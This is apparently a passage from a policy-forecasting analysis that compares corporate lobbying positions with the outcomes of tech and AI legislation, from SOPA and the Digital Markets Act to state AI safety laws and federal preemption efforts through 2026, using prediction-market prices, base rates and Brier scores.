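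Support among companies was also weakening. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reversed its position on 21 November. A month later the House Judiciary Committee published a long list of corporate supporters to show that SOPA was good for business, and opponents used it to choose whom to boycott. The next day a Reddit user proposed leaving Go Daddy, which was on the list and registers web addresses. Go Daddy withdrew its support almost at once. Customers moved more than 80,000 addresses elsewhere within days, according to the *SOPA Timeline* by the campaigners at SOPA Strike.

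On 18 January Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites went dark in protest. ProPublica counted 80 members of Congress publicly supporting the bills and 31 opposing them before the blackout, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. On 20 January Reid postponed the vote indefinitely.

The earlier count was a poor guide because 424 of the 535 members of Congress had not declared a position. The 80 supporters were 72 per cent of the members who had declared, but only 15 per cent of Congress. The bills lost 15 supporters and gained 70 opponents, so at least 55 of the new opponents had previously been undeclared. In the Senate, PIPA had 41 co-sponsors, 19 short of the 60 votes it needed, so the claim that its supporters had the votes depended on senators who had not co-sponsored it.

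The shift against the bills had begun before the protest that Benkler and colleagues credit with deciding the outcome. On 13 January, six Republican senators asked Reid to cancel the vote, and the White House announced the next day that it did not support the bills. The link maps leave out email, Facebook, Twitter and private meetings, so they cannot rule out an important role for Google's lobbyists. But small groups had been organising for more than a year before Google became prominent, so the company probably did not create the opposition. Benkler and colleagues call this a single case under the most favourable conditions, because the topic interested people who were good at organising online and who only had to block a bill.

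### The California Consumer Privacy Act

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, collected enough signatures to put a data privacy measure on California's November ballot. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and there was talk that opponents would spend $100 million.

The evidence of what people expected is weaker here because it comes from after the outcome had started to change. CapRadio (2018) reported that Mactaggart had not expected legislators to negotiate. His pessimism was reasonable, given the record. He said no one had acted on privacy in 25 years because "the big tech companies make sure it never gets anywhere".

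IVN (2018) reported that Facebook stopped funding the opposition to the initiative in April, after revelations that data on 87 million of its users had been misused. By 28 June the opposition had raised $2.15 million, far short of the rumoured $100 million, against $3.05 million for Mactaggart's side, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*. Evan Low, who represented Silicon Valley in the state assembly, told CapRadio that some companies wanted to fight, others wanted a compromise and others thought it was not their battle. Comparing the rumoured sum with the contribution reports would have shown that the industry was less committed than it sounded.

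Mactaggart had until 28 June to withdraw his measure, and he offered to do so if the legislature passed a similar bill first. Companies can usually preserve existing law by blocking a bill, but blocking this one would have left them facing the ballot measure. Suppose the measure would cost the industry 100 units if it passed, had a 60 per cent chance of passing and would cost 20 units to fight. Refusing the bill would have an expected cost of 0.6 × 100 + 20, or 80 units, so companies would accept a bill that cost them 70. Without the ballot measure, they would have fought the same bill. The Association of National Advertisers reasoned this way when it said the bill had "serious defects" but was preferable to the initiative, as Consumer Watchdog's *California Privacy Bill Clears Senate Committee* reported.

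The privacy bill passed by 69 to 0 and 36 to 0, hours before the deadline, and the governor signed it the same day. Like the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on the AI moratorium, these margins are weak evidence of how many legislators liked the policy. Jay Obernolte, then a state assemblyman, argued that the legislature would balance privacy and commerce better than a ballot measure could. He is now a co-author of the draft federal bill to override state AI laws. Legislators published the first amendments to the privacy law within months.

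### The law on online sex trafficking

In August 2017 senators introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), a bill to make it easier to sue or prosecute websites that helped sex traffickers. Backpage, a classified advertising site, had repeatedly avoided liability because a law protects websites from responsibility for what their users post. Google called the bill a "disaster", and Facebook and the Internet Association, a trade group for big platforms, also opposed it. Oracle, IBM, Disney and Hewlett Packard supported it, according to C-Fam, a group that backed the bill.

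In *Internet Companies Drop Opposition To Bill Targeting Online Sex Trafficking* (2017), *Washington Post* reporter Jackman recalled that observers had expected the platforms' opposition to be "a major stumbling block". The Internet Association moved from opposing the bill to supporting it on 3 November, after winning changes to the text. The original bill covered anyone who knowingly helped trafficking "by any means", which the companies feared courts would read broadly. The new version dropped the phrase and held state prosecutors to the federal standard.

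The platforms' executives had also just spent two days answering hostile questions in Congress about Russian interference in the 2016 election. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a critic of the companies, thought the hearings pushed them into backing the bill. The concessions alone would explain the switch, though the hearings may have made the companies more willing to accept the concessions.

Facebook endorsed the bill the following week. A Senate committee then approved it by voice vote without debate, according to Techdirt's *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites Threatened By SESTA?*. Techdirt opposed the bill and complained that supporters were now claiming the backing of "tech" although smaller sites still faced serious legal risks. NetChoice, another internet trade group, still preferred using existing laws. The Internet Association also endorsed the House version,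 FOSTA, in December, and Congress passed a combined law in March 2018. A forecaster who had treated the industry's position as fixed would have missed that the industry objected to particular wording.

### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over competitors'. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, led the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022. Yelp, DuckDuckGo and other smaller technology firms supported it, as did Rupert Murdoch's media companies. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta opposed it. The Los Angeles Times article *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022) reported that the big companies spent $130 million on advertisements, while the smaller firms and consumer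 groups spent $2 million.

Expectations for the bill varied widely. ITPro's *US antitrust bill nearing law faces fierce tech opposition* made it sound close to becoming law, and Axios' *Klobuchar admits tech antitrust vote will have to wait* (2022) called it the Senate's "most-likely-to-succeed" technology antitrust bill. But days after the committee vote, Tobin Marcus, a policy strategist at the investment firm Evercore ISI, had called passage "fairly unlikely". He said the margin overstated support because some Democrats had voted yes partly as a courtesy to Klobuchar, according to Mac OS Ken's *Evercore ISI*. Hemphill's *Prospects are dim for tech legislation in the 117th Congress* (2022) reported that in July Skopus Labs, which calculates bills' chances, gave this one a 4 per cent chance.

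These views are easier to reconcile than they look. The Intercept (2022) had predicted in April that a floor vote would go heavily against the companies, so their best chance was to prevent one. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted commitments from 60 senators before he would schedule it. For a bill in this position:

chance of passing = chance of a vote × chance of winning the vote

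If the bill had a 5 per cent chance of reaching a vote and an 80 per cent chance of winning that vote, its chance of passing would be 4 per cent. A reporter who looked at the likely vote count could be right that the bill had enough support, even if a forecaster who looked at the calendar was right that it probably wouldn't pass.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. Senate vote on the American Innovation and Choice Online* (2022) asked on 16 June whether the bill would get a vote before 30 July, when its sponsors were suggesting one was imminent. "No" became the favourite within an hour. The 81 forecasters finished at 98 per cent for "no", though this is less impressive because the deadline had arrived by then.

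In the spring, Democratic senators Maggie Hassan and Mark Kelly asked leaders to delay the vote until after the elections, while advertisements ran in their states. A group of law professors, some of whom had received Google funding, argued that the bill could limit platforms' ability to remove hate speech. Four Democratic senators then wanted changes that would have lost Klobuchar Republican votes. Schumer never scheduled the vote, and in December congressional leaders left the bill out of the year's final spending package.

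The companies' campaign group said the sponsors never had 60 votes, and the sponsors said they did. Neither claim can be checked because no vote took place. The Los Angeles Times attributed the result mainly to lobbying but also listed partisan gridlock, personal animosity, competing priorities and Klobuchar's perceived inflexibility. Most bills fail even without heavy advertising against them, so this bill's failure alone is weak evidence that the $130 million of advertising worked. Hassan's and Kelly's requests are better evidence, because the advertisements targeted swing states and both senators asked for the delay the companies wanted.

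### The EU's Digital Markets Act

In December 2020 the European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act, which imposes similar rules on the largest platforms, with fines of up to 10 per cent of global turnover. Google, Apple and Meta fought it, and parts of the Biden administration lobbied to soften it. Smaller companies such as the email provider Proton wanted it.

Informed people expected it to pass. That month the law firm Clifford Chance (2020) wrote that binding obligations were probably at least two years away but that the proposals were unlikely to be "significantly watered down". Thomas Vinje, a partner at the firm, told Tech Monitor, "This is a freight train, and no amount of lobbying will stop it." The two predictions are therefore barely independent, and the firm had represented the big platforms' rivals as well as some large companies. Still, both predictions were right, and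 they are consistent with the general record in Brussels.

Lobbying did the companies little good. The New York Times' *Big Tech Turns Its Lobbyists Loose on Europe, Alarming Regulators* (2020) described a Google document, leaked that October, that set out plans to use "academic allies" against the rules and weaken support for them inside the Commission. Google's chief executive apologised to the commissioner it had targeted. The Irish Times' *How big tech lost the antitrust battle in Europe* reported that by early 2022 negotiators had accepted that there would be obligations and were arguing about how strict each should be. France held the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and President Macron wanted a deal before his re-election campaign ended in April. Negotiators reached one in March, and the EU adopted the law in July.

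The American and European proposals had similar aims and faced similar arguments from many of the same companies, so the companies' unity cannot explain why one failed and the other passed. But the procedures and politics differed. American opponents only had to keep a bill off the Senate floor, while in Brussels a Commission proposal was already moving through the legislative process. The European rules would also mainly bind American firms, which European politicians had less reason to protect.

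### What an observer could have seen beforehand

| Case | Outside deadline | Rival organised industry | Defection | Control of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPA and PIPA | None | Internet companies | Business Software Alliance, eight weeks before the blackout | Supporters, until Reid postponed the vote |
| California privacy law | 28 June 2018, for withdrawing the ballot measure | None; one rich individual paid for the campaign | Facebook, about two months before passage | Legislators willing to rush the bill |
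| FOSTA–SESTA | None | Oracle, IBM, Disney, Hewlett Packard | Internet Association, over four months before passage | A committee that had already scheduled a markup |
| US platform bill | The 2022 elections and the end of the Congress | Smaller technology firms and Murdoch's companies | None among the big four; some senators left the supporters' side | A majority leader who withheld a vote |
| Digital Markets Act | French election, April 2022 | Smaller technology firms | None among the largest platforms | A Council presidency that wanted a deal |

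The effect of a deadline depends mainly on what happens if nobody acts. In California, a measure the companies disliked would have gone to the voters. In Washington, the platform bill failed when the Congress ended, so its opponents only needed to delay it. The French election did not threaten the companies with a worse outcome, but it gave the government running the negotiations a reason to finish.

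The presence of a rival industry should, by itself, change a forecast only a little. A rival industry helps legislators who want to say that business is on their side, but four of the five cases had one, and two of those four ended with a new law. It probably matters more when the rivals can reach voters directly, as Wikipedia and Google could in 2012.

Defections gave between eight weeks' and more than four months' warning, but the companies had different motives. Go Daddy was protecting its sales, Facebook was limiting the damage from a scandal, and the Internet Association had got most of what it wanted. What a defector gained can therefore help a forecaster predict what happens next. If it won a change to the text, other companies with the same complaint will probably follow, and the bill that passes will be milder than the one they opposed. If it gained relief from bad publicity, companies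 that aren't in trouble may continue to oppose the bill.

Control of the schedule is the easiest sign to check and probably the most useful for a bill in Congress. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted PIPA to pass and the platform bill to fail. It warned senators that it might include their votes on PIPA in its ratings, and it made a similar threat over the platform bill. The majority leader never held a vote on either bill, so the Chamber lost in 2012 and got what it wanted in 2022.

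### Why memorable cases mislead

The prominent corporate side lost or gave way in four of the five cases, whereas lobbyists defending existing policy usually win. People remember SOPA because it was an upset. In the same years, companies quietly stopped hundreds of bills that no one remembers and no network study has examined.

This selection distorts some estimates more than others. Suppose that 90 of 100 such fights ended as people expected and 10 were upsets, and that a company publicly defected in 18 of the ordinary fights and 6 of the upsets. Defections occurred in 60 per cent of upsets and 20 per cent of ordinary fights, a likelihood ratio of 3, and 25 per cent of the fights with a defection were upsets. If an author writes about all ten upsets and ten ordinary fights picked at random, the likelihood ratio will still be about 3. But on average eight of those twenty fights will include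 a defection, six of them upsets, and readers will conclude that a defection leads to an upset 75 per cent of the time.

The likelihood ratio in the author's sample is still 3, because the author chose the ordinary fights without regard to defections. A reader could combine it with a base rate from elsewhere and get the right answer. But authors like stories in which a company changes sides. If this author kept only the six upsets that included a defection, the ratio would rise to 100 ÷ 20, or 5, and an outside base rate would not correct it.

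The five cases show what can happen. A bill can fail despite the support of more than 400 organisations, and a ballot deadline can make companies accept a law they dislike. The cases also suggest which signs to look for, but not how often those signs are followed by an upset. Companies or trade groups defected before three of the four corporate defeats. Even if the cases were a random sample, that would be compatible with defections preceding anywhere from about 25 to 99 per cent of such defeats.

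A fair sample would start from a list that someone drew up without knowing the outcomes, such as every technology bill named in federal lobbying reports over two Congresses. The researcher would pick bills from it at random, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with lobbyists' issues. One person, without knowing what happened next, would record the four signs as they stood on a fixed date, such as six months before the Congress ended. Another would record each bill's outcome, counting inaction as an outcome.

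Expectations would have to come from dated sources written before the outcomes, such as RAND's archive of forecasting questions. But people mostly write such questions about bills already in the news, so many bills in the sample would have no published forecast. Dropping those bills would bring back the original bias, and the researcher would do better to use the base rate as the expectation for them. The sample would also need to be large. If one bill in ten ended in an upset, 100 bills would yield about ten upsets, and a sign that appeared before six of them could precede anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent of upsets in general.

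## AI policy fights since 2024 compared with their forecasts

Expectations about the older fights have to be pieced together from news reports. Several AI bills since 2024 also have prediction market prices from before the outcome, mostly on Manifold. These markets had only 13 to 61 traders each, so their prices may be no more reliable than one careful person's estimate.

### California's SB 1047

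In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made any developer that spent more than $100 million on training a model write, publish and follow a safety plan. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress. But after the bill's author softened it, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though the company was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, said California should probably pass the bill.

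Newsom had until 30 September to decide on SB 1047. Around 20 September, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77 per cent, a signature at 17 per cent, and the bill becoming law without one at 6 per cent. In related markets, the chance of a veto was 75 per cent and the chance of enactment was 23 to 26 per cent. One of these markets took its question from Metaculus, but Manifold's users set its price too, so the four prices are close to a single forecast.

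Newsom was vetoing about 15 per cent of the bills that reached him, which is odds of 15 to 85. A price of 77 per cent for a veto means odds of 77 to 23. To move from the first odds to the second, traders needed evidence about this bill with a combined likelihood ratio of about 19.

The companies' opposition probably accounted for only part of that. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, including some that trade groups had objected to. SB 1047 differed because prominent members of his party opposed it, and because he said publicly on 17 September that it might have a "chilling effect" on the industry. The price probably already reflected that remark, and a governor's doubts are much better evidence about a veto than a company's.

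Corporate opposition still helped predict the outcome here. The companies wanted to keep existing law and had to persuade only Newsom, who would answer for the decision alone and was widely expected to run for president. Support from Anthropic and Musk did little to offset the opposition. Anthropic's support was lukewarm, and Musk's endorsement gave Newsom little political cover because Musk had announced in July that he was moving two of his companies' headquarters to Texas.

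Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, writing that by covering only the most expensive models it could give the public "a false sense of security". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator, didn't believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill, because Newsom had recently been worrying about harm to small companies. Mowshowitz had supported the bill, but he was right that Newsom's positions were inconsistent. He thought the real reason for the veto was concern for the industry, successful lobbying, Newsom's ambitions, or some mixture of these. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct, and none is much evidence of whether the safety plans would have worked.

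Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he appointed advisers, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help design new rules.

### The last days of the ten-year moratorium

The federal moratorium on state AI laws passed the House by one vote and lost in the Senate 99 to 1, but neither tally measures what legislators thought of it. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that also contained the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted yes, later said she had not known the provision was there and would have voted no if she had.

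Traders commenting on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) argued mainly about the Byrd rule on non-budget provisions. One trader betting on "no" thought the "yes" side did not understand what overruling the Senate parliamentarian would mean. The parliamentarian cleared the provision, but the moratorium failed anyway, so anyone who bet against it only because of the Byrd rule was right about the outcome but wrong about the cause.

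The provision failed because it lost a few Republican votes. On 29 June Senator Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, announced a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to it. They shortened it from ten years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which matter to Tennessee's music industry, provided that those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said the condition would cancel the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted to delete it at about four the next morning. Cruz voted for deletion, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against.

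Deleting the moratorium took 51 votes. The Democrats and their allies had 47, so they needed four Republicans, and 52 voted with them. If the 48 whose votes weren't needed were saving face, as Neil Chilson says, many of them would probably have accepted the compromise two days earlier. The number of senators who really opposed the moratorium could have been anywhere from 51 to 99. The companies that wanted it lost narrowly, and a forecaster who recorded the vote as a rout would have been surprised by how soon they tried again.

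### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's second attempt, SB 53, followed a report by Newsom's advisers and left out much of what companies had fought in 2024. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in early September 2025. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Amazon, opposed the bill.

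Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was at 52 per cent around 13 September, the day the legislature passed SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The price looks too low even without hindsight, because the question covered any new California law mainly about AI safety or regulation, and Newsom signs about 85 per cent of the bills he receives. Lowering 85 per cent to 52 takes strong evidence of a veto, about five times as likely to appear if he were going to veto the bill as if he were going to sign it. His veto of SB 1047 was some evidence, but SB 53 was milder, came from his own advisers' work and had been endorsed by a leading developer. The market had only 13 traders, so the price may also have been out of date.

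After the signing, OpenAI said it was "pleased" because the law opened a path to harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta also praised it. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, quoted both companies in a letter against federal preemption and wrote that "leading AI companies agree this is the right direction". Anthropic's endorsement supports her claim, since it came while the outcome was open. OpenAI's and Meta's remarks are weaker evidence because they came after the bill was law, and OpenAI was praising the route to a federal standard. Supporters of regulation, like its opponents, can read too much into corporate agreement.

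New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and in mid-September a related Manifold market put the chance of a New York AI safety law that year at 63 per cent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after months of negotiation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final version. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the legislature's version required independent audits, but that requirement was dropped during talks heavily influenced by industry.

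Traders favoured the correct outcome, but the question they bet on left out the audits, which the companies were fighting over. A forecaster who gave the act a 63 per cent chance of becoming law, and the audits an even chance of surviving if it did, would have been right to call a law with audits unlikely, at about 32 per cent (0.63 × 0.5).

Illinois kept annual audits in its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it unanimously and all but five senators voted for it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the other provisions take effect a year earlier, according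 to another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The industry was openly divided over the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, but TechNet, a trade association that represents both, told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. TechNet's testimony therefore did not reflect the position of the two developers that the law affects most.

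OpenAI's support did not reflect a general preference for strict rules, since in April it had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed that bill. That month, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. For a company that dislikes conflicting rules, three similar state laws are the next best thing to one federal law, so a forecaster could have predicted OpenAI's support from that interest.

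### Preemption after the Senate vote

Seven weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language in November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

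Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that attorneys general of both parties, from 35 states and the District of Columbia, urged Congress not to block state AI laws. Their agreement should be discounted as a corporate letter would be, because New York's attorney general led the effort with three colleagues, and any attorney general has an interest in keeping the power to enforce state law. The Republicans' signatures carry more weight, because a Republican White House was leading the push to block those laws. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Insurance Journal (2025) called this the second defeat that year for technology giants trying to override state laws through a larger bill.

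President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The companies' agreement was therefore a good guide to whether attempts to override state laws would continue, but a poor guide to whether any one attempt would succeed.

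In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. This was one of seven recommendations summarised by the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank. Another was that Congress should create no new AI regulator. Around 24 March, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) traded at 24 per cent. Under the question's rules, even a narrow override of state AI laws would count, but an executive order would not.

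The price of 24 per cent was reasonable, though only 13 people had set it. It happens to match how often challengers in Baumgartner and colleagues' study won some change within two years, which is a generous base rate for an act of Congress. The president's support for preemption is a reason to go higher, but preemption failed twice in 2025 despite his support, which is a reason to go lower.

Supporters of preemption had been asking for less over time. The House passed a ten-year moratorium, and Cruz and Blackburn agreed on five years. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked only to override "certain" state laws for a "limited period". The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June set a three-year limit. Each reduction made the policy easier to pass, but it was also evidence that supporters had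 found they lacked the votes for more.

Three Republicans and three Democrats released the June draft. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office expected it to override California's rule on disclosing training data and part of its watermarking law. The draft would also replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal versions. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million a day.

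Although the draft had support from both parties in Congress, groups that had wanted such rules objected to its override of state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the override.

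In August the alliance's Caleb Knapp wrote in Fortune that Washington was getting closer to a federal framework "every day". Knapp (2026) was urging Congress to act, and the sentence gives no probability or deadline, so nobody can score it as a forecast, though an unwary reader could mistake it for one.

### What the companies asked for in the summer of 2026

AI companies and their staff signed several joint letters between June and August 2026. The letters contained different requests, so they do not amount to a single demand for regulation.

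In early June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a letter to Congress asking for more safeguards against biological weapons. Their own products had increased the danger, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026).

Microsoft led a letter dated 24 July in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, although they accept, in the text on Microsoft's website, that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models. Willison (2026) counted 235 companies in *Open letters about AI development* and took the letter's aim to be heading off government limits on open-weight models, which makes it a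 request for less regulation.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend even though they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). They had already seen Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta on the list, so their signatures are weaker evidence of independent support. Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter's date, it published a statement saying that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. That position fits Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models, but Google and OpenAI have a similar interest and signed, so commercial interest alone does not explain the split.

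On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They signed as individuals, and the letter does not commit their employers.

OpenAI published a letter on cyber defence on 27 August with more than 100 other signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks and insurers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen replied in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* that the same companies were paying lobbyists to weaken or block binding rules. The reply doesn't name a bill, and the charge is too broad for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both just supported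 the audits in Illinois. But by Public Citizen's account the signatories were asking for public investment and cooperation, which is not a call for rules on AI developers.

The closest thing to a common demand came from three chief executives. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly agreed on a rough set of rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes what they shared. Each wanted a body that could set standards for the most powerful models and restrict access to dangerous ones, and each preferred American leadership to a patchwork of state rules. They differed over what kind of body it should be:

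| Chief executive | Model for the new body | How firmly it would act |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a release outright |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers | Reviews would be voluntary at first, under government oversight |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An international forum would use access to models and markets as leverage |

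These plans would need different action from government. Amodei's agency needs an act of Congress, and Altman's forum needs other countries to agree. Hassabis's starting point was voluntary reviews, and he would have something close to that even if Congress did nothing, because Trump had signed an order in June setting up voluntary reviews of new models by federal agencies. A forecaster who gave some federal scheme a 30 per cent chance and considered the three plans equally likely would give each only 10 per cent.

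In September, after Anthropic researchers issued safety warnings, senators called for AI rules and OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story.

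Early expectations were modest. On 14 September Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive company and said that the Senate Commerce Committee's talks could advance that week. The next day PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman both thought AI development should slow down, but that doing so would be harder.

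On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They also asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, but wanted states to keep the right to go further. The companies and their critics disagreed about whether a federal law should replace state laws, the question that had divided senators in 2025, but a headline could have reported consensus because both sides wanted a federal law.

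The Senate draft contains both safety rules and an override, so a company's support for it doesn't show which of the two the company wants. It would be useful to ask a lobbyist whether the company would back the same rules without the override. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported an audit requirement that overrode nothing, which is some evidence that they would accept the Senate draft's rules for their own sake. The evidence isn't strong, because a government power to block releases could cost them far more than an annual audit.

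Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws by early December 2026. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC was still contesting federal efforts to override state laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) suggested that the midterm results could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

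The March price of 24 per cent should be well out of date. It covered 285 days, of which 28 remained on 6 December. If every day had carried the same chance of a law passing, the remaining chance would be

1 − 0.76^(28 ÷ 285) ≈ 3 per cent

Congress often puts leftover measures into its last bills of the year, so the final weeks may warrant more than a proportional share of the probability. If they accounted for half of the original 24 points, the remaining chance would be 12 ÷ 88, or about 14 per cent. A forecaster who found no preemption language in the year-end bills should stay near the lower figure.

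### The seven fights side by side

| Fight | Visible corporate position | Divisions | Dated forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Most large developers against | Anthropic and Musk mildly in favour | Veto 77%, about 20 September 2024 | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 |
| Ten-year moratorium | Trade groups in favour | Anthropic's chief executive against | Hendrix on 22 June 2025: path "procedurally clear" | Senate removed it, 1 July 2025 |
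| SB 53, California | Trade groups against | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted federal or European equivalents | 52% for any such law, about 13 September 2025 | Signed, 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Industry pressed for a weaker law | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version | 63% for a state law, about 13 September 2025 | Signed without audits, December 2025 |
| Preemption in the defence bill | Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal override | Anthropic had opposed the earlier moratorium | – | Left out, December 2025; executive order followed |
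| SB 315, Illinois | TechNet objected to audits | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | – | Signed with audits, 6 July 2026 |
| Federal framework, 2026 | Leading developers wanted national rules | They disagreed about the regulator and its powers | 24% for preemption by 3 January 2027, about 24 March 2026 | No law by early December 2026 |

Companies blocked one bill, for which they needed only a governor's veto, and Congress has not yet given them the override of state laws they asked for. Both results fit the usual advantage of existing policy. The three state laws fit less well, because trade groups defended the status quo and lost. But New York's law was weaker than the bill, and in all three states at least one of the largest developers had stopped resisting, which a forecaster who tracked only the trade groups would have missed.

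The three state markets with a clear result all favoured the outcome that occurred. If their prices of 77, 52 and 63 per cent were exactly right, all three favoured outcomes would occur 25 per cent of the time (0.77 × 0.52 × 0.63). Traders who picked sides by tossing a coin would get all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. The record is therefore about twice as likely with accurate prices as with coin tosses, which should only slightly raise confidence in the markets.

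The markets also beat the base rate only because of SB 1047. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, averages the squared gap between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. The three market prices score 0.14. Giving every bill on a governor's desk an 85 per cent chance of being signed would have scored 0.26, mostly because SB 1047 was vetoed. On SB 53 and the RAISE Act alone, that forecast would have scored 0.02 and the markets 0.18.

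The seven cases are related, so counting them as seven overstates the evidence. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, SB 53 exists because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the three preemption fights were attempts at much the same policy by much the same people. If the correlation between cases is 0.5, the formula for independent voices makes them worth about 1.75 independent cases. The two preemption attempts that failed in 2025 are also only weak evidence about the next one. If each had been an independent try with a 78 per cent chance of success, both would still have failed about one time in twenty.

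## Judging whether a policy is reasonable when companies agree about it

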